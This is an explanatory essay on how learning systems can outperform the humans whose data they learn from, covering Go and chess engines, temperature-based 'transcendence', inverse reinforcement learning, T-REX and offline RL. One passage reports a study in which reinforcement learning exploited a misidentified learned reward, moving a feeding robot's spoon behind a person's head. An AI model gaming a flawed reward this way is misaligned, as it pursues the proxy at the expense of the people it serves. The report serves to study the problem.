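| AlphaGo Master | Yes, at the start | 60–0 online against top professionals | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | none reported | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | No | none reported | 3,055 |

The last two rows differ by 2,130 points, which shows how much the search still adds to a network trained to copy it.

AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master both started with human games, but reinforcement learning and search then allowed them to beat even the best humans. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, ended up stronger. It beat Master 89–11 in a 100-game match with two hours per player, close to the 87% score predicted by its 327-point rating lead.

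It is unclear how much of that lead came from dropping human data. Master had the same architecture, search and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the older program's handcrafted input features and fast playouts. Any of these differences could have weakened it. The best-controlled comparison is between the two 20-block networks, but the human-trained one had no reinforcement learning. Neither experiment isolates the effect of starting with human games and then continuing with self-play.

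AlphaGo Zero rediscovered some of what people knew about Go. Three hours into training, it focused on capturing stones, as human beginners do. Later it found several corner sequences that professionals use, and then began to play previously unknown variations more often. One of the first things human players learn is the "ladder", a chain of captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned it only much later in training. People had evidently found many good moves over centuries of play, though self-play reached them in a different order and then found new ones.

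### AlphaZero brings the method to chess

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, again starting from random play. It trained for four hours, with 5,000 specialised processors generating its games, before it overtook the 2016 version of Stockfish, which used a handcrafted evaluation function. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million, so AlphaZero's network must have guided a much more selective search.

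Silver and colleagues also found that AlphaZero discovered all 12 of the openings people play most often, and played each frequently during training. Deep Blue had needed a database for its opening moves, but AlphaZero worked out many of the same moves from the rules. This suggests that human opening theory was broadly sound, and that a strong enough learner could do without it.

### Engines learn from engines, and human games train models of people

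Top chess programs now learn mainly from computer play or computer evaluations of positions. Leela Chess Zero learns through self-play. According to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), Stockfish 16 has a network trained on the evaluations of an earlier Stockfish, which relied on human rules of thumb. Some human chess knowledge may therefore survive in Stockfish, even though nobody trained the network to copy human moves.

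Human games are also used to train programs that predict which move a person will play. The best-known of these are the Maia models. Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 on games from January 2023 to July 2025, sampled so that every skill level had equal weight. They gave the network both players' ratings and the last few positions as well as the current one. Maia-3 predicted the human move in 57.1% of 884,049 test positions. The previous best accuracy was 55.9%, achieved by a network more than four times as large that also used search.

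Maia-3 and Leela share an architecture called Chessformer, which is different from Zhang and colleagues' ChessFormer, a 2024 model that learned from weak amateurs' games. Chessformer treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and adjusts the connections between squares to suit the position. This helps because two squares that are far apart may be closely linked if a bishop or rook can move between them. Leela's gain of over 100 rating points held at each of three time limits. For comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 points in the 14 months of work between versions 16 and 17. Leela's tournament wins were a knockout cup and two other events of the Top Chess Engine Championship.

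The Leela version of the network learned from self-play games that an earlier Leela had produced with search. In early experiments, Monroe and colleagues found that the type of network that had produced the games made almost no difference to the new network's strength. They concluded that the strength of the player that supplies the targets matters much more.

Search also improves the imitation of very strong players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) took the 16 moves to which a smaller version of Maia-3 gave the highest probabilities, scored them with Stockfish, and trained a small network to revise the probabilities. In blitz games by players rated above 3000 on Lichess, the share of correct predictions rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. For players rated 2500 to 2800, it barely changed. The gain was greatest where Maia-3's top-ranked move failed for a tactical reason and the player had avoided it. Elite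 players apparently avoid such mistakes by calculating, which a network that makes a single quick prediction does not fully reproduce.

Carlson's data also shows how hard it has become to find records of the best human play. Before filtering, 76% to 98% of the 3000+ data came from chess programs or from accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules, so a model trained on the unfiltered games would have learned largely from machines. The final test at that level covered 105 people.

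### Human positions with an engine's answers

In a paper first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues extracted about 530 million positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position. They trained their network on the resulting 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, rather than on the players' moves. A single copy of Stockfish would have taken 8,864 days to produce these estimates.

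A network with 270 million parameters learned to predict these estimates. It rates every legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. It does not look further ahead, and it cannot rely on memorized positions, because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data.

The network trained on positions from human games, but the judgements it learned to imitate came from Stockfish. Using human games ensured that it practised on positions that actually come up in play. Because the players did not supply the answers, the result is little evidence about whether a program that imitates people can surpass them. The relevant limit was Stockfish's strength, which the network did not reach. In games against other programs on Lichess, the network had a rating of 2299, and the version of Stockfish that produced its training data had 2713. With that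 gap, the network should score about 8% of the available points against Stockfish.

The network is called "grandmaster-level" because it reached a rating of 2895 against human opponents in Lichess blitz. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the label in *Beyond Search-Imitation*. They point out that online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings, and that nobody has tested any of these networks at classical time limits, where players have hours to think. It is safer to describe the network as stronger than most people at online blitz.

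Without search, Leela's Chessformer network is even stronger than the 2299-rated network. It was rated 2374 in a tournament on the same scale, using less than a fiftieth of the computation per move. It, too, learned by imitating search.

### Training for play without search

Learning to copy a search does not quite prepare a network to play without one, and Miłosz and colleagues identify two mismatches. The first is that Leela's network learns how a search divided its simulations among moves, but a program that cannot search must choose the single move with the best chance of winning. The second is distribution shift, because the training positions come from games in which both sides searched, and a weaker player without search reaches different positions.

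Their remedy was to continue training by self-play without search, using game results as the reward. In each position, they also penalised the network for dropping moves that the original had rated as promising. After about 2,000 training steps, the best version gained 16.6 rating points, with a margin of error of 8.3. In 1,000 games against the original, it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321. Miłosz and colleagues add that they chose this version from many, so part of this small gain may be luck.

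A further test showed that a narrow measure of skill can be misleading. Training on chess puzzles alone raised a network's accuracy on 100,000 puzzles from 93.9% to 96.8%, the largest gain in the study. But the network then lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original, and its rating fell by about 258 points. Unlike puzzles, most positions in a real game have no winning move to find.

The self-play gains on puzzles came mainly from moves that the original network had nearly chosen. In 71% of the puzzles that network had failed, the solution was its second choice. Self-play could make such moves the first choice, but the resulting network solved none of the puzzles where the original gave the solution a probability below about 5%. A network is rarely rewarded for a move it almost never plays. AlphaGo Zero dealt with this during training by adding random noise to the network's probabilities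 at the start of each search, so that any legal move might be tried.

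## Can a model play better than every player it learned from?

AlphaGo's first network copied strong amateurs and apparently ended up weaker than they were. Maia 1, an early Maia model, ended up stronger than the players it copied. Its builders trained it only to predict the moves of Lichess players rated 1100 to 1200, but Zhang and colleagues report that it consistently performs at around 1500, and they name it as the main inspiration for their work on transcendence. The Maia team, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, had already suggested a reason in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*. They compared playing against this program to playing against a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

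### Exact imitation gives only the average

Zhang and colleagues turned the committee idea into mathematics. Suppose that $k$ contributors supply the data, and that contributor $i$ chooses action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability $\pi_i(a \mid s)$. If everyone contributes equally to the records of every situation, a perfect imitator learns the mixture

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i(a \mid s).$$

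Each action in each situation earns a reward, and $R(\pi)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ over a set of test situations. A model with policy $\pi$ transcends its data if $R(\pi) > \max_i R(\pi_i)$, where $\pi_i$ is the policy of the $i$-th player it learned from.

At temperature 1, a model chooses actions in the proportions it has learned. To make a move, it in effect picks one contributor at random and plays as that person would. Each contributor decides an equal share of the moves, so the model's average reward is the mean of theirs and cannot exceed the best contributor's. More data or a larger network would not help, because the proof already assumes unlimited data and a network that can fit any pattern.

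### Low temperature as a vote

Lowering the temperature means the model no longer matches the average of the players it learned from. A program usually raises each learned probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

In a position where players choose the best move 40% of the time and each of four errors 15% of the time, a model at temperature 1 also plays the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 64% of the time, at 0.25 about 93%, and close to zero every time. The errors are more common in total than the best move, but no single error is as common. Zhang and colleagues call this majority voting, although the winning move needs only more votes than each of its rivals.

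In another position, 35% of players find the best move, 45% make the same tempting blunder and the rest play various other moves. Choosing the most common move would always be wrong here, while a player picked at random would be right 35% of the time.

A game contains positions of both kinds. If every contributor has the same odds and all errors are equally serious, always taking the top choice beats the contributors when more than about 37% of positions are of the first kind. So a model can be consistently wrong in many positions and still play better than every player it learned from.

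Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperature produces transcendence exactly when a policy that always takes the top choice would beat the best contributor. They then give two cases in which this must happen. In one, a single contributor plays perfectly except for occasional random moves. Those moves are spread over all the options, so the best move remains the most common choice.

In the other case, each contributor plays perfectly in some kinds of position and at random in the rest. If one of ten contributors understands a position with 30 legal moves, that player adds 10 percentage points to the best move's share of the vote, and the other nine together add 3 points to every move's share. The best move gets 13% and every other move gets 3%, so the vote picks the best move even though nine of the ten players are guessing.

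### Three models and their rating caps

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained three models called ChessFormer, each with 50 million parameters, on Lichess games from January to October 2023. They capped the players' ratings at 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for the third. The models read and wrote games one character at a time and were not given the board position. If a model failed to produce a legal move in five tries, it lost the game.

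Every model played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. The team had rated these levels at about 1552, 1842 and 2142 by having them play Maia programs on Lichess, so the models' ratings are based on games between programs.

At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. In a closer analysis, the team put ChessFormer 1000 at about 1450, still some 450 points above the best player it learned from. ChessFormer 1500 stayed near its own cap. The two successful models passed their caps only at low temperature, as the theory predicts.

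The average Lichess player is rated around 1500, so the models that surpassed the weak players they learned from played at about the level of an ordinary online player, still about 1,500 points below the best humans.

These models also only approximated a vote on moves, because they generated each move one character at a time. Suppose 40% of players move a pawn to e4, 30% move a knight to f3 and 30% move the other knight to c3. Both knight moves begin with N in chess notation, so a model that always picks the most probable character starts with N and plays a knight move, even though e4 is the most popular move.

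### The gain comes from a few positions

To find out where the improvement came from, the team analysed 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 played at low temperature against the weakest Stockfish level. For each of its moves, they drew 100 alternatives from the same model at temperature 1 and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each. On average, the estimated chance of winning was 2.15 percentage points higher after the low-temperature move. That move was also among Stockfish's top choices more often, matching its first choice 29.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% at temperature 1.

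Lowering the temperature made little difference in most positions, but in some it raised the expected chance of winning by more than 5 percentage points. In one of the paper's examples, Black has a single move that avoids losing a lot of material, and the model plays it more consistently as the temperature falls. A weak player may play sensibly for 20 moves and then lose the game with one oversight, so a model that avoids such oversights can play much better without any new knowledge of chess.

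Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert's reach, or that low temperature produces new abstract reasoning. ChessFormer 1000's better moves were ones that players rated below 1000 already made fairly often.

The team also tested language models of 163 million to 7 billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions, and the answers improved at low temperatures. This supports the idea that low temperature removes noise from text as well. But the team did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training data, so the result does not show transcendence.

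### Does diversity explain the third model?

ChessFormer 1500 failed even though it used the same method and learned from better players. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. They argue that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. The difference between 1500 and 2000 is knowledge that few of the contributors have, so a vote among them will not supply it.

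As a check, the researchers took a million games from each data set and calculated the normalised entropy of the moves played in each position that occurred more than 100 times. This is 0 when everybody plays the same move and 1 when every legal move is equally common. The average was lower in data sets with higher rating caps, which fits their explanation.

This is weak support, though. Entropy depends on how the votes are divided, not on which move is good. In the position with a 40% favourite and four moves at 15%, the entropy would be the same if the favourite were a blunder, and the vote would then always be wrong. Stronger players may also agree more because more of them find the right move. The check compared only three models and could cover only common positions, mostly from openings and endgames, since nearly every position after about move 16 is unique. In a separate simulation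 with five artificial contributors, the team could vary the diversity directly, and transcendence appeared when diversity was high and the temperature was low. But the simulation made the contributors' errors random, which may not be true of human players' errors.

Another possible explanation is that all three models ended near 1500 because a small network that never sees the board can't play much better than that. A later comparison counts against this. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, matched a new chess model against several older ones, all without search and all playing their top legal move. CHSM8 learned from players rated 1800 and above. Over 200 games it beat the ChessFormer trained on players up to 1500 by 163 wins to 7, with 30 draws, a lead of about 363 rating points. It beat Chess-GPT, a model of the same size and format as ChessFormer, by only 166 points. This indirectly puts Chess-GPT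 some 200 points above ChessFormer, so the design can support stronger play, and the rating cap on the data looks like the more probable limit. (CHSM8's own lead is harder to interpret, because its network is four times as large.)

### Mistakes that players share

Voting works when players make different mistakes, but much evidence suggests that they often make the same ones. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) examined 24.6 million decisions by online players in positions with at most six pieces. Computers have solved all such positions, so we know for certain which moves throw away a win or a draw. Measures of a position's difficulty, such as how many of the legal moves are blunders, predicted mistakes much better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock.

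Blunders therefore collect in certain positions. A vote can still find the right move if the players who go wrong there choose different wrong moves, but often they choose the same one. The Maia team found that even when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time. If Maia played its top choice, it would make the same blunder in those cases and avoid it in the rest, though it might make a different error. In one position the team describes, the Maia models predict a tempting but wrong pawn move for players rated up to about 1500, and a vote among players below that level would not correct it.

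Imitation also preserves broader habits. *Modeling the Centaur*, a 2024 paper on teams that combine a human-like program with a stronger one, looked for known human biases in Maia's moves and found that Maia captured pieces, gave check and castled more readily than Leela. Maia did not show the reluctance to move pieces backwards that chess writers have described in people. These preferences are not always mistakes, but averaging over many players keeps whatever most of them share.

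In 2025 a very large group of people played a game against Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the group chose each move by popular vote and that each side had 24 hours per move. The game used a randomised starting position, which made memorised openings less useful, and it ended in a draw after 32 moves. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, published on Chess.com, that the group nearly lost the game on move five, when a move that gave away a piece received 35% of the vote and finished 700 votes behind the chosen move. The group cast about 508,000 votes over the whole game, or roughly 16,000 per move on average, so a small swing would have changed the result of that vote.

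The draw is impressive, but it is one game, and the voters did not choose their moves independently. Five coaches, including a grandmaster, gave them analysis, and players posted more than 30,000 forum comments. Discussion can spread a good argument from one person to thousands, which doesn't happen when a model counts moves that strangers played in separate games.

### Voting among strong players

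Tests with stronger contributors do not show that voting adds several hundred points at every level, which would make a model trained on grandmasters far better than any human. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie on 91 million blitz games. (The first author is Yiming Zhang, not the Edwin Zhang of the transcendence paper.) Each game came with the players' ratings, so the researchers could set Allie to play like someone of a given strength. They had several versions play people on Lichess.

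When Allie chose moves at temperature 1 and imitated players of its opponent's strength, it performed at 1134 against people rated about 1100, close to the level it was imitating, as one would expect from the theorem about averages. Against people rated about 2500, the same version performed at 2136. Always playing its top-choice move raised this to 2260, 240 points below the players it was imitating, and it lost 75% of its games against opponents rated above 2400.

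Without search, the model misses some of what strong players calculate, so it starts out weaker than the players it learned from, and voting makes up only part of the difference. Allie reached a rating of 2528 when the researchers added search.

A model's rating can also depend heavily on its opponents. In these games, the version that took its top choice performed at 2260 against players rated about 2500 but, with the same settings, at 1799 against players rated about 1100. The Maia models, matched to their opponents' level, performed at 1251 against 1100-rated people, a much smaller lead than the one that inspired the transcendence paper. The size of the effect for weak players is therefore uncertain, and ChessFormer's "about 1500", which comes from games against three levels of one engine, is probably a rough figure.

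Badanin trained 14 models, each on the games of a single player, including Hikaru Nakamura, Garry Kasparov and Bobby Fischer. All of them started from a model rated 1890, on a scale set by games against a weakened Stockfish. At that rating, a program scores about 35% against an opponent rated 2000. After training, every model was still within 40 points of its starting strength, far below the level of the players it copied. The Nakamura model moved closest to its player's style, and its rating fell to 1850.

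### Choosing the contributor who knows

The theorem about averages assumes that every contributor supplies the same share of the records in every situation. This assumption fails for writing, because lawyers, for example, write most of what is published about law. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the chess experiment, describes three ways a model can surpass its contributors. Two of these are "skill denoising", which removes scattered errors, and "skill selection", which occurs when the data on each topic come mainly from people who know it.

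Suppose that a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 30% of questions about cryptography, while a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If each of them writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that imitates this text exactly will score

$$0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 78\%.$$

It passes both contributors at temperature 1, without any voting. If both wrote equally about everything, it would score 60%, no better than either.

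For two contributors $a$ and $b$, the paper proves that selection at temperature 1 requires

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a(s) - r_b(s))\,(g_a(s) - g_b(s))\big] > 0.$$

Here $r_a(s)$ is the reward that $a$ earns in situation $s$, and $g_a(s)$ is the share of the records of that situation that come from $a$. The inequality means that the person who is better at something must also tend to supply more of the data on it. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. If one person is better at everything and writes most of the text, the inequality holds, but the other person's contributions still make the model worse than the better person.

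Some selection may also happen in chess. People who often play a particular opening usually know it better than others do, and they supply most of the recorded games in it.

### Invented facts and simulated contributors

Abreu and colleagues tested these ideas with facts instead of chess moves. They took the structure of a real database with about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, and replaced every name with an invented one so that no language model could have learned the answers beforehand. Simulated contributors wrote short paragraphs such as "The place of death of X is Y", and the researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, on those paragraphs.

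In the denoising test, each contributor knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. With 100 contributors, about 20 had the right answer on a typical fact, and the wrong answers of the other 80 were spread over many names. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed near 20%, the level of a single contributor.

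This is close to the best possible case for voting, because the researchers drew each contributor's errors independently. Human misconceptions are seldom independent. If 30 of the 80 had believed the same false answer, the model would have learned that answer instead.

The selection test divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and made each contributor knowledgeable about some of them. A setting called $\alpha$ controlled how closely contributors kept to what they knew. With $\alpha = 1$, contributors wrote nothing about clusters they didn't know, while with $\alpha = 0.8$ they still wrote down 20% of the facts they came across in those clusters. Accuracy rose with $\alpha$, and with enough contributors it came close to 100%, even when each knew only 1% or 10% of the whole.

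Abreu and colleagues present selection as the answer to misconceptions that non-experts share. But their procedure, as described, gives each contributor randomly chosen false facts, so it does not really test shared misconceptions. Some of the success may therefore come from voting. The test does show that a model can combine knowledge from many specialists and contain far more of it than any one of them has.

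However, selection can make the model at most as good as the best contributor on any single topic. That is a high standard if the best human in the field wrote much of the text about it.

### Answers that no contributor could give

The third mode, "skill generalization", covers questions that no contributor could answer alone. Suppose one person knows who wrote the screenplay of a film, and another knows which award that writer won. Neither can say which award the film's screenwriter won, but a model that learned from both might.

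A model could learn such two-step answers by memorising each one or by learning to combine single facts. Abreu and colleagues argue that a learner with a preference for simple solutions will combine facts once memorising takes more storage. In their idealised analysis, this happens when

$$|D| \ge |F| + c,$$

where $|D|$ is the number of two-step examples in training, $|F|$ is the number of single facts and $c$ is a fixed cost for combining. For instance, 100 facts can support several hundred two-step answers, and a learner that stores only the facts needs much less space.

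The experiment used a larger model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. It trained on six million paragraphs of single facts and up to 80,000 two-step examples, each using only facts known to one contributor. The test questions combined facts from different contributors.

| Method | Accuracy on questions that join two contributors' facts |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common answer of the right kind | 20% |
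| All 80,000 two-step examples | 34% |
| The same, with more varied phrasing | 37% |
| Writing down the intermediate step first | over 60% |

Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples, so the model had learned something about combining facts. But it still failed on about two thirds of the questions, even though it had learned nearly all the single facts. According to the paper's formula, 80,000 examples against 54,500 facts should have been enough for full combination, unless the formula's constant term is very large. Real networks are evidently less strongly biased towards simple solutions than the idealised learner is.

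Writing down the intermediate step helped most. The model first names the screenwriter and then looks up that person's award. Each step is now a question that some contributor could answer, so the problem becomes one of selection again, as Abreu and colleagues note.

Of the three modes, only generalization could take a model past the best human on a single question, because it can produce answers that no person already knows. A person with both contributors' notes could easily have worked out the answers in this experiment. The same ability might produce something nobody had noticed if it were applied to longer chains of facts, or to facts from fields whose experts rarely read each other's work. The paper does not test that, and its framework leaves out what it calls "skill discovery", which means acquiring a skill that none of the contributors had.

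## How can a robot or game agent outdo the people who demonstrated the task?

A vote among players removes the errors they don't share, but it can only choose a move that many of them made. Besides actions to copy, demonstrations give clues about the person's goal and show what happened after each action. A system that learns the goal or the consequences can look for better actions by itself, including some that nobody demonstrated.

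### Working out the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain recorded behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then look for behaviour that earns more of that reward. A driver who keeps touching the kerb while parking probably wants to stop neatly between the lines, and a system that worked this out could park better than the driver.

The trouble is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, considered someone who already acts optimally. A reward $R$ explains that person's policy $\pi$ if no other action would have earned more in any situation:

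$$Q_R(s, \pi(s)) \ge Q_R(s, a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

where $Q_R(s,a)$ is the total reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. If $R$ is zero everywhere, both sides are always zero and the condition holds, so a reward of zero "explains" any behaviour at all. Doubling every reward makes no difference either.

Other ambiguities do more harm. If a woman walks to the same café every morning and her friend works there, a reward for coffee and a reward for seeing the friend fit the records of her walks equally well. The two rewards lead to different behaviour only if the friend changes jobs. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that, in one broad class of problems, watching someone pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments can identify that reward, up to a constant. Even perfect records from a single environment are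 generally not enough.

Researchers therefore have to add assumptions. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, leaving only the weights unknown. For driving, the features might be speed and the distance to other cars. Their method aims to do about as well as the expert, whatever the expert's true weights are.

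These methods can do little better than match the expert. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, attribute this limit to the usual assumption that the demonstrator is close to optimal, which treats a mistake such as touching the kerb as something the driver wanted to do.

### The path the pilot meant to fly

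If someone attempts the same task several times, the differences between attempts help to separate mistakes from intentions. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, used these differences to teach radio-controlled helicopters aerobatics. They inferred the path their expert pilot intended, which is easier than inferring a general reward function, and then rewarded the control program for keeping the helicopter close to that path.

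The pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the team kept roughly the best five flights. Their algorithm treats each flight as a noisy copy of one intended path, flown at a varying pace. It alternates between aligning the flights in time and estimating the path, and it weights its estimate toward paths that obey the helicopter's physics. Simple averaging would fail because one flight may be a second ahead of another, and the average of two flyable paths may be impossible to fly. The team also supplied advice that a novice pilot would get, such as that a good flip stays in one place.

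The team had previously written target paths by hand, but this repeatedly failed for the "tic-toc", in which the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings like an upside-down pendulum. With an inferred path, the helicopter flew the tic-toc on the first attempt. Data from its own flights then helped improve the model of its physics, which cut the typical position error in one airshow from 3.29 metres to 1.75.

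The program usually kept to the intended path more consistently than the pilot, who agreed that it flew better than he had in his demonstrations. An earlier paper on the method, *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (2008), reports the same result for every manoeuvre tested. The program therefore outperformed the only pilot it learned from, but nobody compared it with the world's best pilots.

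It also flew "chaos", a manoeuvre in which the helicopter flips over and over while spinning rapidly about its vertical axis, although the pilot had demonstrated only the flips. The engineers deserve much of the credit, because they redesigned the controller to handle the flips separately from the spin.

### Learning from ranked attempts

The helicopter method needs a demonstrator whose attempts are nearly right. If all the attempts are poor, a combination of them will probably be poor too. Brown and colleagues addressed this with Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), which also requires a ranking of the attempts from worst to best.

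T-REX trains a network to give a reward to each situation, so that better attempts get higher totals. For an attempt $i$ and a better attempt $j$, with predicted totals $\hat R_i$ and $\hat R_j$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\hat R_j}}{e^{\hat R_i} + e^{\hat R_j}}.$$

If the network predicts 3 for the worse attempt and 5 for the better one, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it swaps the two totals, the loss is 2.13. A reward of zero everywhere, which "explains" any behavior, gives a loss of 0.69 on every pair, so training moves away from it.

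A reward that fits the ranking often keeps rising for play better than the best attempt. In *Breakout*, a game about knocking out bricks with a ball, suppose three players clear 10, 20 and 30 bricks. A network that learns to reward cleared bricks will rank them correctly, and it will give a higher total to a game with 200 cleared. Reinforcement learning can then train an agent towards such a game, even though no one has played one.

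Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with the score hidden from the network. Each game had 12 ranked demonstrations from programs at different stages of training. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games, and in four it scored more than twice as much. In *Breakout*, the best demonstration scored 32 and T-REX averaged 221. It did worse only in *Hero*, where it scored no points and the best demonstration scored 13,235.

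A smaller test used games by human novices, again 12 for each title, ranked by their true scores.

| Game | Average novice game | Best novice game | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Video Pinball* | 2,864 | 4,210 | 20,000 |
| *Q\*bert* | 440 | 875 | 6,869 |
| *Space Invaders* | 290 | 470 | 1,092 |
| *Ms Pacman* | 818 | 1,360 | 551 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 1,275 | 2,600 | 0 |

T-REX outscored its best contributor in three games out of five, though a dozen games played by novices are not hard to beat. *Ms Pacman* and *Montezuma's Revenge* both involve finding a way through a maze while balancing several aims, as does *Hero*. In such games, making further progress doesn't always mean doing more of what worked earlier.

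The rankings don't have to be perfect. When paid online workers compared videos of the original Atari demonstrations, they ranked between 59% and 88% of the pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. For simulated walking robots, assuming that a learner's later attempts were better than its earlier ones often worked about as well as using the true ranking.

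In the worst demonstrations for one of the walking robots, a two-legged "cheetah", the body crawled forward by at most about 12.5 units. T-REX extrapolated from these to a similar but faster crawl that covered 46.9 units, but a program trained on the true reward covered 199.

### When the learned reward goes past the goal

A reward can rank every recorded attempt correctly and still misrank new kinds of attempts. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found a clear case of this with a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. In nearly all the training attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Below are two rewards that fit such attempts, with positions in centimetres from the mouth.

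| Position of the spoon | Reward for closeness | Reward for moving backwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind | −10 | +10 |

The two agree as long as the spoon stays in front of the face. The network learned something like the second, and reinforcement learning then moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and even behind it.

An ordinary test did not reveal the problem. After training on about 52,000 comparisons, the learned reward gave the better of two attempts a higher score in 97.6% of test pairs. Yet the robot trained on it succeeded in 60.3% of attempts, compared with 99.0% for a robot trained on the true reward. In a reaching task, a learned reward with 96.6% accuracy on the test pairs led to 10% success, because the arm folded up and spun. Human error was not the cause, since software generated the comparisons from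 the true reward.

This is a more damaging form of distribution shift. A cloned policy gets into unfamiliar situations by accident, but reinforcement learning searches for situations with a high predicted reward and can find ones where the prediction is too high. Tien and colleagues recommend collecting data that covers more situations and asking for new comparisons as the policy changes. A person who saw the spoon going behind the head could rule out the second reward by objecting once or twice. T-REX has the same weakness, since it collects all its rankings before training the policy.

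### Joining routes that no one person knew

An agent can also outdo its demonstrators when the reward is already known. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts and their rewards, without new trials. It can combine a good part of one person's attempt with a good part of another's.

Take a town with places A, B, C, D and E, where a trip earns one point if it ends at C and nothing otherwise. Ann knows the way from A to B, but then always turns off to D and gives up. Ben starts at E, reaches B and knows the way from there to C. Neither has ever travelled from A to C. Let $Q$ be the most reward that a traveller can get after each recorded step, using only steps that somebody took. Working backwards gives

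$$Q(B \to C) = 1, \qquad Q(B \to D) = 0,$$
$$Q(A \to B) = \max(1, 0) = 1.$$

Ann's step from A to B is worth a full point, even though she failed on every trip where she took it. The best policy is to go from A to B as Ann did, then to C as Ben did.

Imitation would not reliably find this route. If Ann and Ben made equally many trips, a policy that copies them based only on its current location will turn towards C half the time. If its input also includes where it came from, it will follow Ann's route to D every time. Training only on the successful trips doesn't help either, because none of them started at A.

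The method works only if both people pass through the same situation and the system can recognise it as the same. That is easy with named places but harder with camera images, since no two are identical. The method also has to guard against wrong estimates for actions that nobody tried. Suppose the network wrongly estimates that wading through a river at B is worth two points. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system would try wading and correct the estimate, but it can't do that when it has only fixed records.

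For this reason, many methods keep the new policy close to the recorded behaviour. One well-known solution, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in $\pi^*_{0.6}$, set out before adapting it to robots, is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{data}}(a \mid s)\, e^{A(s,a)/\beta}.$$

The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much better an action turns out than the average outcome from that situation, and $\beta$ controls how far the policy may move from the records. Half of the recorded trips through B reached C, so the average outcome from B is 0.5. Turning to C has an advantage of +0.5, and turning to D has an advantage of −0.5. With $\beta = 0.25$, the chance of choosing C rises from 50% to 98%. Nobody in the records waded through the river, so the probability of wading stays at zero.

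### Demonstrations first, then practice

An agent can learn the results of actions missing from human records by trying them itself. AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from self-play, and DeepMind's AlphaStar later did the same in *StarCraft II*, a war game in which players command many units in real time and can't see the whole map. After imitating human games, AlphaStar played better than about 84% of active players. After further training against many different versions of itself, it ranked above 99.8% of active players in 2019, though top professionals could still beat it.

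The internet has a huge number of videos of people playing *Minecraft*, a game about gathering materials and building, but they don't show which keys the players pressed. In Video PreTraining (2022), OpenAI paid people to play while software recorded their key presses, and used the recordings to train a network to infer the keys from the picture. That network then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video for behavioural cloning. After further training with reinforcement learning, the resulting policy made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, a task that usually takes a skilled person more than 20 minutes. Reinforcement learning from an untrained network got almost no reward, because random key presses almost never lead to the later steps. Training on the human videos first made those steps likely enough for reinforcement learning to improve them.

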